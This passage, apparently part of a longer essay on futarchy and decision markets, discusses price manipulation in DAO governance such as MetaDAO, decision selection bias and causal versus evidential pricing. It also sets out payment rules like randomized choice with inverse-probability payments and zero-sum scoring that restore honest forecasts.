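Participants did manipulate prices, but the effect was modest. These averages include the half of cases where lying wasn't profitable, and prices there were no worse than in the versions without an incentive to lie. In the other half, the researchers' estimates imply that the share of misleading prices rose from about 19% to 27% in the middle rounds. The error rate was high even without an incentive, which suggests that many participants were bad at setting prices. Random choice didn't discourage lying, and it made the decisions much worse.

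In the second experiment, 186 people traded in pairs, with a clock showing when each round would end. Teschner and colleagues found no difference between rounds where the higher price determined the action and rounds where the computer chose it at random. They conclude that manipulation disappears once a second trader is present.

That seems too strong. When participants traded alone, an incentive to lie raised the combined error in the two prices by 5.7 percentage points. In the paired experiment, the corresponding estimate was −0.6 points with a standard error of 5.0, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the first. The second trader also knew the true contents of both urns, which made false prices as easy as possible to recognize. Traders in a real decision market would rarely be so well informed.

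While testing the software, the researchers were tempted to push prices toward what they believed, as traders are used to doing, instead of manipulating them. But they point out that open markets are more likely to attract a few people who know how to exploit the rules. They suggest closing a market at a random time, so that nobody can be sure of trading last. The American Civics Exchange, which ran markets on political outcomes, adopted this rule after it found traders moving prices just before its monthly deadline.

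### Organizations that run on conditional prices

Some decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, now use futarchy. A DAO holds money on a blockchain and makes decisions by rules written into software, usually through votes weighted by how many of its tokens each member owns. MetaDAO, on the Solana blockchain, offers decision markets instead of votes. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* gives the example of a DAO that pays out too many new tokens as rewards. The members who receive the rewards would probably vote against a cut. Under futarchy, a contributor can propose to cut rewards by 70% and let traders judge the effect.

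For each proposal, MetaDAO opens two markets in the DAO's own token. A trade in the "pass" market counts only if the proposal passes, and a trade in the "fail" market counts only if it fails. The goal is a high token price, so the proposal passes if the token's average price is at least 3% higher in the "pass" market than in the "fail" market. According to Bankless' *the beauty of futarchy*, anyone can make a proposal for a small fee, and software carries it out automatically if it passes.

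Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World* explains that the second market is needed because traders could otherwise compare the "pass" price only with the token's ordinary price. The ordinary price would rise as people came to expect a good proposal to pass, and the difference would disappear. The report also describes a proposal to build a product called Futard.io. The proposal traded for the standard three days and failed.

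Use remains limited. Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model* mentions two well-known projects, Jito and Drift, that have tried some form of governance on MetaDAO, but both also have pages on a platform for ordinary token voting. A MetaDAO founder admitted underestimating how hard the system would be to learn. Researchers who design such systems still take the theoretical problem seriously. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026), a research plan funded by another DAO, cites Othman and Sandholm's result as a reason to think that making decisions by markets is hard.

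### How a proposer can make a bad proposal pass

Unlike the traders in Othman and Sandholm's model, someone who asks a DAO for money has a stake in the decision. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, an analysis published on an Ethereum research forum in August 2026, describes five ways such a person can raise the "pass" price above the "fail" price without adding matching value. Its examples require a gap of 2%.

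The simplest manipulation is to buy "pass" tokens. Suppose a proposer asks for $1 million for her own consulting company to do work the DAO doesn't need. The token is worth $1.00 if the proposal fails and $0.98 if it passes. To get it passed, she has to hold the "pass" price at $1.02, so she overpays by 4 cents for every token that other traders sell her. If they sell her 10 million, she loses $400,000 on the tokens and collects $1 million. Traders would have to sell her 25 million tokens to wipe out her gain.

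If the proposal fails, her purchases are voided and she loses only the cost of submitting it, so she pays for the purchases only when the manipulation works. The last trader, by contrast, has her false trade refunded when she gets her way.

Many token holders won't sell to her, even if they think the proposal is harmful. Selling a "pass" token means leaving the DAO for cash if the proposal passes, not voting against the proposal. Someone who believes the token is worth $1.50 would rather keep it and accept a 2% loss than sell at $1.02.

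A proposer with something useful to offer can use the same method to avoid doing the work. In another example, she asks for $300,000 to arrange a partnership that would cost her $180,000 to deliver. If the proposal passed and she did nothing, the token would be worth $0.99, so she would lose 3 cents on each token she bought to hold the price at $1.02. She delivers only if that loss would exceed $180,000. If skeptics sell her 4 million tokens, she skips the work and loses $120,000. If they sell her 10 million, skipping it would cost her $300,000, so she delivers, and she has no trading loss because the token is then worth what she paid. A lawsuit won't help if the proposal's terms let her decide whether to deliver.

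She can also discourage people from betting against her by being vague. Suppose she asks for $750,000 for a trading arrangement worth $150,000 and says the details are confidential. A skeptic who sells a million "pass" tokens at $1.02 makes $26,000 if the deal is as bad as it looks. But if the secret details are good, the token may be worth $1.08, and he loses $60,000. If he puts the chance of that at 40%, he expects to lose $8,400, so he doesn't sell, even though he thinks the proposal is probably bad. Honest proposers sometimes have a reason to hide details too, because they can buy "pass" tokens cheaply before revealing them. Secrecy is therefore a less reliable sign of a bad deal.

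A proposer with power over the DAO can lower the "fail" price instead. A company that supplies money for trading the DAO's token asks for $500,000 to renew a service worth $100,000, and threatens to withdraw if refused. The overpayment reduces the token's "pass" value to $0.99, but the threat reduces its "fail" value to $0.965. The proposal needs a "pass" price above 0.965 × 1.02 = $0.984, so it passes without any false trades. This is closer to outcome manipulation than price manipulation. The prices correctly show that the DAO is better off paying, and a system that follows the higher price can't commit to refusing threats.

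The fifth method is to time a proposal so that it passes mainly when good news about it arrives. This exploits the difference between a conditional price and a causal effect.

### Arbitrage, averages and gatekeepers

Hanson's argument that a manipulator's losses reward the traders who correct her only partly applies here. In the consulting example, a seller expects to make 4 cents per token, but only if the proposal passes. If opponents sell enough to defeat it, their trades are void too and they earn nothing. The profit motive is therefore weaker than in an ordinary market, where traders who correct a price get paid for it.

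Letting people who own no tokens bet against the "pass" price would bring in more opposition. The August 2026 analysis recommends this, but notes that these traders would still worry about what the proposer knows.

One reader of the analysis argued that token holders would react more strongly than its examples assume. If a DAO approves one wasteful payment, it will probably approve others, so the token's total value should fall by much more than the cost of the first. He recalled a developer who asked to be hired by an organization that was cutting staff. Hiring the developer might have cost 1% or 2% of the organization's value, but the reader would have valued the token 5% to 10% lower if the proposal passed.

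The author replied that passing one proposal doesn't change the rule for the next. It may only reveal an existing weakness, although it could also encourage further attempts. The reader's argument is strongest against threats, since a larger discount on the "pass" price makes giving in look worse. It is weaker against overpriced payments, because an enthusiastic holder may still refuse to sell at 10% below his own valuation.

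MetaDAO's use of average prices is a good defense against last-minute trading. In a three-day market, a proposer who traded only in the final hour would have to raise the "pass" price by 144% to raise the average by 2%. But averaging doesn't stop someone who is prepared to hold the price up for all three days. Opponents have longer to sell to her, but her total cost still depends on how many tokens they are willing to sell. Delphi Digital warns that averaging also causes problems, such as counting early prices even after traders have learned that those prices were wrong.

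According to the analysis, someone has to review proposals before trading starts. Reviewers could reject vague terms, require enforceable promises to deliver, and penalize anyone who makes threats. But they could also let their own harmful proposals through and block proposals from other people. The author knows of no other defense against all five attacks, so a DAO that adopts futarchy to avoid relying on a few trusted people may still have to appoint some.

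## Why the price of a choice is not its effect

A decision market can mislead even if every trader is honest. A conditional price estimates the outcome if people take a certain action, and they usually have a reason for taking it. If the circumstances behind that choice also affect the outcome, the price reflects them as well as the action's effect. Hanson calls the resulting gap between price and effect "decision selection bias."

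### A dismissal that would help

Suppose traders know that a firm is equally likely to be strong or weak, but only the board knows which. Dismissing the chief executive would add $5 to the share price either way, raising it from $110 to $115 if the firm is strong and from $70 to $75 if it is weak. There is a 90% chance that the board will dismiss her if the firm is weak and a 10% chance if it is strong.

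Trades on the share price after a dismissal are void unless the board dismisses her. When the board does dismiss her, the firm is weak nine times out of ten, so the conditional price is 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 115 = $79. If she stays, the firm is probably strong, and the price is 0.9 × 110 + 0.1 × 70 = $106. A shareholder who compares the two prices would conclude that dismissing her costs $27 a share, when it adds $5.

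Both conditional prices are accurate, as someone could confirm by checking the results at many such firms. If the board dismissed her whatever the firm's condition, the shares would be worth $95 on average. But a trader who paid $95 in the dismissal market would lose an average of $16 when the trade counted, because the firm would usually turn out to be weak.

The apparent effect of dismissal is the true effect plus a term for what the decision reveals. A strong firm is worth $40 more than a weak one, and its chance of being strong is 10% if the board dismisses her and 90% if it doesn't:

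apparent effect = 5 + 40 × (0.1 − 0.9) = −27.

The board doesn't have to follow the firm's condition this closely to make the prices misleading.

| Chance of dismissal if weak | Chance of dismissal if strong | Price if dismissed | Price if kept | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | $95 | $90 | +$5 |
| 55% | 45% | $93 | $92 | +$1 |
| 60% | 40% | $91 | $94 | −$3 |
| 75% | 25% | $85 | $100 | −$15 |
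| 90% | 10% | $79 | $106 | −$27 |

The advice in this example is wrong whenever the first column is above 56.25%. The threshold is this low because the firm's condition matters eight times as much as the dismissal. If dismissing her added $35 instead of $5, the prices in the bottom row would correctly favor dismissal, but they would show a benefit of only $3.

Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* describes a board that knows what the shares would be worth under each choice and always picks the better one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the time the shares would be worth $100 if the board kept its chief executive and $90 if it dismissed her, and half the time $60 if it kept her and $80 if it dismissed her. Traders who don't know which case they are in should favor dismissal, since it gives an average of $85 against $80. But the board keeps her only in the first case and dismisses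 her only in the second, so the conditional prices are $100 for keeping her and $80 for dismissing her. These prices mislead shareholders and anyone else who can see only the prices, though not the board, which already knows the better choice.

Hanson has wanted to run such markets on the share prices of Fortune 500 companies, conditional on whether the chief executive leaves in the next quarter (Open Philanthropy, 2014). He guessed that they would cost about $1 million to set up. These markets would be prone to the bias because the companies' boards would know things that traders didn't.

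### How the criticism developed

Hanson raised the problem in a talk in October 1999. In his 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, he warned that prices may contradict what traders know if the traders expect the decision-maker to use information they don't have. He proposed letting decision-makers and their advisers trade, so that prices would reflect what they knew. He also proposed telling traders when the decision would be made.

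He also thought the problem was uncommon. He diagrammed different relationships between the share price if the chief executive stays and the price if she leaves, and found few in which the bias reversed the advice. The diagrams show that a reversal requires a particular pattern, but not how often real decisions fit it.

Other writers later found the problem independently. In *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anders_H (2015) imagined a market on whether North Korea would launch a nuclear attack on the United States if Hillary Clinton won the 2016 election, or if Jeb Bush did. His example has seven equally likely scenarios, and everyone knows what they are. North Korea attacks in two of them, and changing the winner would not change that, so the chance of an attack is 2/7 whoever wins.

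Clinton wins in three of the seven cases, with an attack in one of them, so the price of an attack conditional on a Clinton win is 1/3. Bush wins in four, also with an attack in one, so the price conditional on a Bush win is 1/4. Voters who followed the prices would choose Bush for safety, although every trader knows that the choice makes no difference to the risk of an attack. The prices differ because Kim Jong-un's hold on power affects both the election and the chance of an attack. Clinton wins half of the cases where he stays in power and only a third of those where he falls, and attacks happen only if he stays. Epidemiologists call this confounding, which means that two things are related because they share a cause.

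One remedy is to run separate markets for each value of the shared cause. If Kim stays in power, the chance of an attack is 1/2 under either candidate, and if he falls, it is zero. Since he has a 4/7 chance of staying, the overall chance of an attack is 2/7 under either candidate. This works for one known cause, but ten yes/no causes would require 1,024 combinations for each candidate. Traders might also disagree about which causes to include.

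In *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight compared conditional markets to observational studies, in which researchers record what people do without assigning them to do it. Dynomight pointed out that the outcome might even cause the action. Suppose an ineffective climate treaty becomes law only if rising emissions frighten voters. Emissions would then be higher where the treaty passed, so a conditional market would make the treaty look harmful.

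Betting on a later outcome rules out this kind of reverse causation. For example, traders could forecast a company's share price in two years, given that the board dismisses the chief executive next month. But the delay doesn't remove confounding. If there are rumors that a new owner hates the chief executive and might wreck the company to spite her, her dismissal would suggest that the rumors are true. The conditional price would fall even if she was bad at her job.

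Screening can bias a conditional price too. The blogger Scott Alexander had suggested using markets to predict whether he would reinstate a banned commenter if he read that person's appeal. Suppose an assistant shows him only appeals with at least an 80% chance of success. The chance that an appeal succeeds if he reads it is then at least 80%, even for appeals so poor that he will almost certainly never see them. Dynomight concluded that traders would bid every price up to at least 80%. A reader replied that buying every contract priced below 80% could still lose money, because better-informed traders might sell only contracts on appeals that Alexander was going to reject. Even if that strategy lost money, the screened appeals would still succeed more often than the rest.

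### Evidential and causal choices

In 2017, Caspar Oesterheld argued that futarchy follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Causal decision theory instead recommends the action that would cause the best outcome. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal*, a 2024 forum post, describes the difference as "in worlds where thing happens" versus "if I make thing happen".

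Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about Newcomb's problem, which Hanson connected to decision selection bias in 2002. You can take just a closed box, or both that box and an open one containing a thousand dollars. A very good predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the open one. A conditional market would price taking only the closed box at close to a million dollars, and taking both at little more than a thousand. Evidential theorists therefore take only the closed box. Causal theorists take both, because their choice can't change what is already in the closed box.

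In the chief executive example, both theories favor dismissing her. A board that knows the firm is weak can expect $75 if it dismisses her and $70 if it keeps her, and a board that knows the firm is strong can expect $115 and $110. The prices favor the wrong choice because the decision reveals information to the traders that the board already has. A commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* (EDT is evidential decision theory) made a similar point. The commenter said that the two theories agree about everyday choices, but a market that estimates evidence and one that estimates causes can differ on them, so the labels may be misleading. Futarchy's defenders therefore can't dismiss the criticism as an old dispute between philosophers.

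The post argues that real markets already estimate causal effects to some extent, because people and institutions sometimes act at random. This is true, but a little randomness doesn't help much in the chief executive example. If the board decided by tossing a coin 5% of the time, the apparent effect of dismissal would rise only from −$27 to −$25.40. The board would have to toss a coin more than 84% of the time before the prices favored dismissal. The post also proposes the stronger remedy of letting bets count only when chance picks the action.

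### Letting the prices decide

Hanson and Anders_H propose a solution that doesn't require random choices, in which the decision-maker commits in advance to follow only the closing prices. In the chief executive example, if traders don't know whether the firm is strong, the prices under this rule are $95 for dismissing her and $90 for keeping her. If traders discover that the firm is weak, the prices are $75 and $70. The advice is right in both cases, because someone who can see the closing prices learns nothing more from the decision.

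But most traders must bet before they know the closing prices. In 2025, Dynomight used a bent coin to explain why this matters. In a simple version, the coin is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of heads, so its average chance is 40%. A contract pays a dollar if the coin lands heads, but it counts only if its price closes above 50 cents. If other traders are likely to find out the coin's type, the price will close above 50 cents only for the better type. The contract is then worth 60 cents to a trader who doesn't know the type, even though she thinks heads has only a 40% chance.

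Some readers answered that this reasoning works only for a trader who relies on others to set the final price. A trader who pushes the price from 49 to 51 cents herself can't treat the new price as evidence that others have found the coin to be good. If nobody else trades, she has paid 51 cents for a contract worth 40. Dynomight agreed that a trader who knows she is last has a reason to bid what she believes. But she may also gain by bidding a price she doesn't believe on one action to get another one chosen.

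### The two coins

Dynomight also gave an example in which the market may favor the worse of two options. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. When trading ends, the organizer flips whichever coin has the higher price and cancels the trades on the other. Someone who wants heads and can't learn anything more should choose coin A.

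A trader may still prefer a contract on coin B if someone is likely to find out which kind of coin it is before trading ends. If it always lands heads, the contract's price will rise, the organizer will flip the coin, and the contract will pay a dollar. If it always lands tails, the price will fall below that of coin A's contract and she will get her money back. A contract on coin B is therefore worth almost a dollar to her, while one on coin A is worth 60 cents.

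Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, turned this into a real market. He published the odds and arranged to reveal coin B's type 24 hours before trading closed. Traders bid coin B up to about 90%, far above coin A, although coin A was more likely to land heads according to the rules. Another user opened derivative markets on the two coins to try to close the gap, but it remained. After the reveal, the main markets closed at prices that matched the coins' real chances.

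Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, worked out what coin B should cost before the reveal if the organizer ends up flipping the wrong coin with probability α. Coin B lands heads when the organizer flips it in a fraction 0.59(1 − α) of all cases and tails in a fraction 0.41α, so its price should be

0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α].

This is a dollar if mistakes never happen and 59 cents if the choice is as good as random. A price of 90 cents implies a 14% chance of a mistake, though traders may also have stopped buying because they had better uses for their money.

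Dynomight took the early prices in Bailey's experiment as confirmation that conditional markets don't estimate causal effects, but accepted that the closing prices did. The early prices were biased, but they didn't cause a bad decision because only the closing prices determined which coin to flip. Anyone who had relied on the early prices would have chosen the wrong coin.

Dynomight then changed the rules so that the bias could last until the close. Each day the organizer draws a number from 1 to 30. Trading closes immediately if the number is 1, and the organizer reveals coin B's type if it is 2. Any other number changes nothing, so the close and the reveal are equally likely to come first. Suppose coin B has the higher price until the reveal. In 200 runs, the reveal comes first in about 100, and the organizer then flips coin B only in the 59 runs where it always lands heads. In the other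 100, the organizer flips coin B without knowing its type and gets 59 heads. Coin B therefore lands heads in 118 of its 159 flips, which makes a contract on it worth 74 cents.

That is above coin A's 60 cents, so if trading closes before the reveal, the organizer flips the worse coin. Coin B is only one percentage point worse here. But by the same calculation, it would have the higher price even if its chance of being the good kind were only 43%, which would make it 17 points worse than coin A.

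Hanson agrees that both versions produce strongly biased prices, and that in the second the bias can last until just before the decision. He attributes this to a sequence they share, in which traders set a price, new information arrives, and then someone decides. He thinks organizers can avoid this sequence in practice. If they don't know when they will have to decide, they can open a new market just before each possible decision, with three options: flip coin A now, flip coin B now, or wait. A contract on flipping coin B now would be worth 59 cents, because no reveal could affect whether it counted, and one on coin A would be worth 60. If the organizers could be sure of waiting until the reveal, the chance of heads would be 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × 0.6 = 83.6%, so waiting would have the highest price and be the best choice.

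### Information that arrives during trading

Hanson's solution requires a short period in which the prices count. *Decision Selection Bias* recommends announcing that period and paying more for information just before it starts, so that traders reveal what they know by then. MetaDAO defends against last-minute manipulation by averaging prices over three days, which conflicts with Hanson's solution because a lot of new information can emerge in that time.

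Suppose Bailey had used a three-day average and revealed coin B's type 12 hours before the end. If coin B traded at 90 cents for the first 60 hours and then fell to zero, its average would be 75 cents. He would have to flip it even though everyone knew it would land tails.

Traders who foresaw this would pay less at the start, but some bias would remain. If coin B trades below 72 cents for the first 60 hours and then turns out to be the bad kind, its average will fall below coin A's 60 cents. A buyer during those hours gets a refund if coin B is bad and a dollar if it is good, so she can't lose. Traders should therefore bid it up to at least 72 cents, even though it has only a 59% chance of landing heads. A shorter average reduces this problem but makes late manipulation cheaper.

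Some critics think a market could create the bias without any news from outside. They imagine a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square, which would slightly reduce national welfare. If traders believe markets approve such extravagance mainly in good times, they will pay more for contracts that count only if the project goes ahead.

Suppose welfare is 100 in good times and 60 in bad times, each equally likely, and the bull reduces it by 2. If the market approves the bull in 80% of good times and 20% of bad times, the price given approval is 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 58 = 90. The price given rejection is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68. The price is higher given approval, even though the bull reduces welfare, because approval is evidence of good times. By the same reasoning, a market might reject a helpful economic rescue because approving one would suggest that a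 crisis was coming.

The critics argue that such a belief can sustain itself. A trader who has learned that times are good buys approval contracts because she expects the market to approve the bull, and her buying makes approval more likely. A small trader who thinks the bull is wasteful can't profit from being right, because if she buys rejection contracts and the market approves the bull anyway, she only gets her money back.

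A trader with more money could profit, however. If everyone can tell from the prices that times are good, approval contracts trade at 98, while a rejection contract would pay 100 if the bull lost. She can reverse the decision by buying rejection contracts until their price passes 98, and she makes money on every contract. But other traders may take her buying as a sign that times are bad and push the price back down. The critics' model assumes a link between approval and good times and calculates its effect, so it can't show how often traders would come to believe in that link or how long the belief would last.

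### What the two sides still dispute

Both sides accept the arithmetic. Hanson accepts that conditional prices can mislead when the decision depends on information the prices don't include. Dynomight accepts that Bailey's closing prices were right, but still thinks conditional markets are useful if people treat them with the same caution as observational statistics. Both also agree that prices conditional on a random choice estimate causal effects.

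Dynomight and Hanson disagree about who has the burden of proof. Dynomight wants futarchy's supporters to state the assumptions under which prices reflect causes. Hanson has largely done so by requiring that no information arrive between the price and the decision, but it is unclear how often an organization can meet that requirement. One defender on Manifold called the coin market artificial because real traders never know the odds exactly and because Bailey revealed the crucial fact at a scheduled time before the decision. The first point is fair, but the second seems weaker, since companies publish their results and governments publish economic figures on known dates.

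There is little direct evidence either way. In another Manifold experiment, a market played a best-of-seven match of rock, paper, scissors against a user called Tumbles, with prices determining the market's moves. Tumbles fixed each move before trading opened, and he could also bet, except in the last 12 hours of each round. The market won 4–3, but a player choosing at random would win such a match half the time. Hanson plans laboratory experiments on how to choose an action from a history of conditional prices.

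Some forecasters are trying to work within these limits. FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, treats a forecast about a decision as causal only if a specific person is deciding, that person supplies the context, the decision is soon, and it would be hard to reverse. Asking for context resembles Hanson's advice to share what the decision-maker knows, and a decision made soon leaves less time for news to arrive. FutureSearch thinks its approach works for choosing grants, where a foundation can explain its reasons and decide quickly. A market on whether a chief executive will leave in the next quarter would usually lack the necessary context, because boards rarely tell the public why they might dismiss someone.

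## Payment rules that restore honest advice

A trader in a decision market loses no money by lying about an action if the lie keeps the decision-maker from taking it, because the trader's money is then returned. Several proposed fixes make the lie costly or remove the reward for it, but each requires something decision-makers often can't provide.

### Leaving part of the choice to chance

A trader can lose money by lying about an action if the decision-maker might still take it. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) build a payment rule on this idea in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*. After seeing the closing prices, the decision-maker gives every action a probability above zero and draws one at random using those probabilities. He then pays each trader her usual score for that action, divided by the probability he gave it.

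Suppose there are two actions with probabilities φ₁ and φ₂, and a trader expects to score S₁ if the market on action 1 counts and S₂ if the market on action 2 counts. Her expected payment is

φ₁ × (S₁/φ₁) + φ₂ × (S₂/φ₂) = S₁ + S₂.

The probabilities cancel, so she expects to earn what she would if both markets always paid out. Her trades can still influence the choice, but she gains nothing from that influence.

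In the earlier example of the last trader's lie, a market maker uses the logarithmic rule with b set to $100. Action 1 trades at its true chance of success, 50%, and action 2 trades at 45% although its true chance is 25%. Suppose the decision-maker now takes the action with the higher price 99% of the time and the other action 1% of the time.

| What the last trader does | Expected gain with refunds | Expected gain with divided payments |
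|---|---|---|
| Corrects action 2 | $0 | $8.57 |
| Also pushes action 1 down to 20% | $8.57 | −$13.74 |

Her lie leaves action 1 with only a 1% chance of being drawn, but if the decision-maker draws it, the rule multiplies the payoff from her false trade by 100, so the lie still costs her the full $22.31 on average. Chen and her co-authors compare the rule to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions he rarely marks unless he multiplies their marks to compensate.

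The decision maker can wait for the closing prices before setting the probability of choosing each action, then give almost all of the probability to the action that looks best. Traders only need to trust that every action will have a nonzero probability.

The payments become rare and very large. The honest trader in the table earns nothing 99% of the time. When the decision-maker draws action 2, the trader loses $5,878 if the action succeeds and gains $3,102 if it fails. The sponsor's maximum loss on that market rises from $69.31 to $6,931. The sponsor can bring it back down by cutting b to $1, but the trader's expected reward for the correction then falls to about nine cents. Few people would do much research for that, and a trader who dislikes risk might refuse to trade.

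The decision-maker must also take whichever option the draw selects. In this example, that lowers his chance of success only from 50% to 49.75%. But if one of the options is disastrous, traders may doubt that he would ever take it, and once they believe there is no chance he will, they can again lie about it without penalty. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the commitment may not be credible.

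Their result also covers only one trade at a time. Someone who can trade again later may still bluff, as in an ordinary market. If traders can't infer anything about one action from what they know about the others, earlier results on prediction markets imply that prices will eventually reflect all their information. It is an open question whether this holds when the actions are related.

### Why the division removes decision selection bias

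The same division corrects the gap between a conditional price and a causal effect. In the earlier example, the board dismisses the chief executive 90% of the time if the firm is weak and 10% of the time if it is strong. The price conditional on dismissal is therefore $79, although shares would average $95 if the board always dismissed her.

Suppose the board really draws lots with those probabilities and divides each payment by the probability it used. After a dismissal, it multiplies traders' gains and losses by 1.11 if the firm was weak and by 10 if it was strong. Nine out of ten dismissals happen at weak firms, but each dismissal at a strong firm counts nine times as much, so weak and strong firms have equal weight overall and the price is $95. By the same calculation, the price if she stays is $90, so the difference is $5, the true effect of dismissing her. The board can even use its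 private information, as long as it never makes either choice certain.

Information that arrives during trading does no harm either. In the coin experiment on Manifold, traders bid coin B up to about 90 cents because they expected a refund if it turned out to be the bad kind. If the organizer sometimes flips the coin with the lower price and divides the payments by the probability of choosing that coin, a buyer at 90 cents expects to lose 31 cents (0.59 × 10 − 0.41 × 90 = −31). The contract is worth 59 cents to her because coin B has a 59% chance of landing heads.

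All of this works only if the payments use the real probabilities. If the board claims to have tossed a fair coin but acted on what it knew, every trade gets the same weight and the price of dismissal drops back to $79. Most boards couldn't name the probability that they would have decided otherwise. Boeken and colleagues think it is unclear whether anyone could find an unbiased estimate to use in its place.

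### Contracts that traders can buy

Dividing a score by a probability is awkward on an exchange because a trader may end up owing far more than she expected. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, turn the rule into contracts that traders pay for in advance. A contract on "action 2 fails" pays one dollar divided by the probability of choosing action 2 if the decision-maker takes action 2 and it fails. Otherwise it pays nothing, and the trader gets no refund. If action 2 has a 1% chance of being chosen, the contract pays either $100 or nothing. Wang and Pfeiffer prove that traders expect the same profit as under the original rule.

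In their numerical example, both actions start at 50% and b is $1. A trader buys two contracts on the success of action 1 for $1.43 and one on the failure of action 2 for $0.62. If action 2 has a 1% chance, their formulas give these worst cases:

| | Trader's largest loss | Organizer's largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Scores divided by the probability | $62.01 | $37.99 |
| Contracts paid for in advance | $2.05 | $97.95 |

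The trader can't lose more than she paid, so the organizer doesn't have to worry about her failing to pay. But he takes on the risk himself, and he can't know in advance how large it will be, because someone can buy equal numbers of "succeeds" and "fails" contracts on action 2 without moving its price. Each pair is a fair bet that costs $1 and has a 1% chance of paying $100, and the organizer has to honor every pair he sells. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take over this risk by selling such pairs themselves.

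### Testing scientific studies at random

Choosing at random is easier to accept when a bad choice only wastes some money. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a project to forecast which social and behavioral science findings would hold up if the studies were repeated. The defense research agency DARPA wanted confidence scores for about 3,000 publications but planned only about 250 replications.

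In an ordinary market, traders would concentrate on the studies they expected the project to test. If the project also used market prices to decide which studies to test, traders could manipulate prices to get their most profitable bets settled. The researchers solve this by giving every study some chance of a replication and dividing payments by that chance. If the chance is 5%, for example, winning bets pay 20 times as much. The project could give doubtful studies a higher chance without changing what anyone expects to earn.

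The first round covered 300 claims. Of 508 eligible participants, 218 made a total of 1,729 trades, fewer than six per claim. Earlier markets on 104 studies had correctly predicted 73% of the replication results, but researchers had arranged to replicate all of those studies. A trader who expects 19 out of 20 bets to pay nothing may put less effort into each.

Results also took about a year to arrive, so the project awarded monthly prizes using a proxy for the truth. This method, called surrogate scoring, works if the proxy's error rates are known. Suppose the proxy is wrong 20% of the time, whether a claim is true or false. A forecaster then receives

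(0.8 × her score if the proxy is right − 0.2 × her score if it is wrong) / 0.6.

On average, the errors cancel and she gets the score she would have received from the true answer. The project estimated both the proxy and its error rates from the participants' own forecasts across many questions. In principle, an organizer could use the same method to pay for forecasts about actions that nobody takes. However, if most forecasters share a mistake, the proxy will probably contain it too, and those who avoided it will lose money.

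### Paying the adviser a share of the result

A decision-maker who won't choose at random can pay for a successful outcome instead of an accurate forecast. Chen and her co-authors imagine a company choosing between solar and wind power. It asks one expert which to build and offers her a percentage of the profit. If she thinks solar has a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance, and her share would be $10,000, she expects $6,667 from solar and $4,000 from wind. She recommends solar, and the company can follow her advice every time.

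This is a small version of McCarthy's conclusion that the way to motivate a contractor fully is to sell him the business. It also helps address outcome manipulation, because an expert who can influence the project now has a reason to make it succeed.

The arrangement suits any decision-maker who wants to maximize an expected value, such as average profit. But Chen and colleagues prove that it can't work for everyone. Someone who would rather toss a coin between two actions than take either for certain can't get their preferred choice this way.

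The share gives the expert no reason to state accurate probabilities. She earns the same if she says solar has a 90% chance, provided the company still builds it. Boeken and colleagues attribute a general version of this payment to Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2020), and show how to add a bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be small enough that she would never recommend a worse action to get it. In the example, choosing wind would cost her $2,667, so a bonus of at most $2,000 is safe. But the company has to know roughly how far apart the two options are before it hears from her.

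The principal must also state what he wants in a form that can determine a payment, which is a harder problem. A company that pays an adviser a share of next year's profit may get advice to skip maintenance. Hudson (2024) adds in *Joint Scoring Rules* that the approach can fail if an outcome changes what the decision-maker wants or whether he can report it honestly. For example, an adviser paid by a client's reported satisfaction may profit by recommending something addictive.

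The idea is also hard to extend to a group, because nobody has worked out how to divide the credit among several experts who each contributed. A market maker that charges each trader for the forecast she replaces brings back the incentive to choose whichever action had the most inaccurate price.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's alternative needs neither a random choice nor a statement of the principal's goals. Two or more forecasters each predict the result of every action. After the decision-maker acts, each forecaster receives

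her score on the action taken − the average score of the others on that action,

where the scores come from an ordinary strictly proper rule. The payments add up to zero, so this is zero-sum scoring. A lone expert likes predictable actions because they earn her a better score. With zero-sum scoring, a more predictable action improves her rivals' scores too, and the improvement cancels when she subtracts them.

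The decision-maker also needs a rule for conflicting reports. In Hudson's main version, the decision-maker believes the most favorable forecast for each action, then takes the action whose forecast is best. This rule matters for the proof, though it sounds reckless.

Suppose two forecasters, Carla and Dan, both know that action 1 has a 50% chance of success and action 2 has a 25% chance. The proof shows what they can report in a Nash equilibrium.

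1. Either forecaster can report the true chances. Nobody can beat an honest report on average, so an honest forecaster expects at least zero whatever the other one does. Since the payments sum to zero, both must expect exactly zero in equilibrium.
2. Suppose Carla overstates action 2 at 55%, and the decision-maker takes it. Dan can report 25% without changing the choice, because the decision-maker believes the higher number. With the logarithmic rule and b at $100, Dan expects to win $18.60 from Carla. That is more than zero, so this can't be an equilibrium.
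3. Suppose Carla understates action 1 at 20%. Dan can report 50%, and the decision-maker takes action 1. Dan expects to win $22.31, so this can't be an equilibrium either.

Therefore, in every equilibrium, both forecasters report the truth about the best action and the decision-maker takes it. The same argument works for any number of actions and outcomes, and for two or more forecasters.

Hudson also proves that any symmetric rule with these guarantees must be zero-sum. A symmetric rule treats all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, so the theorem doesn't rule out paying a share of the profit, which treats profit and loss differently. But it suggests that a group of forecasters is unlikely to give honest advice unless their payments are designed to produce it.

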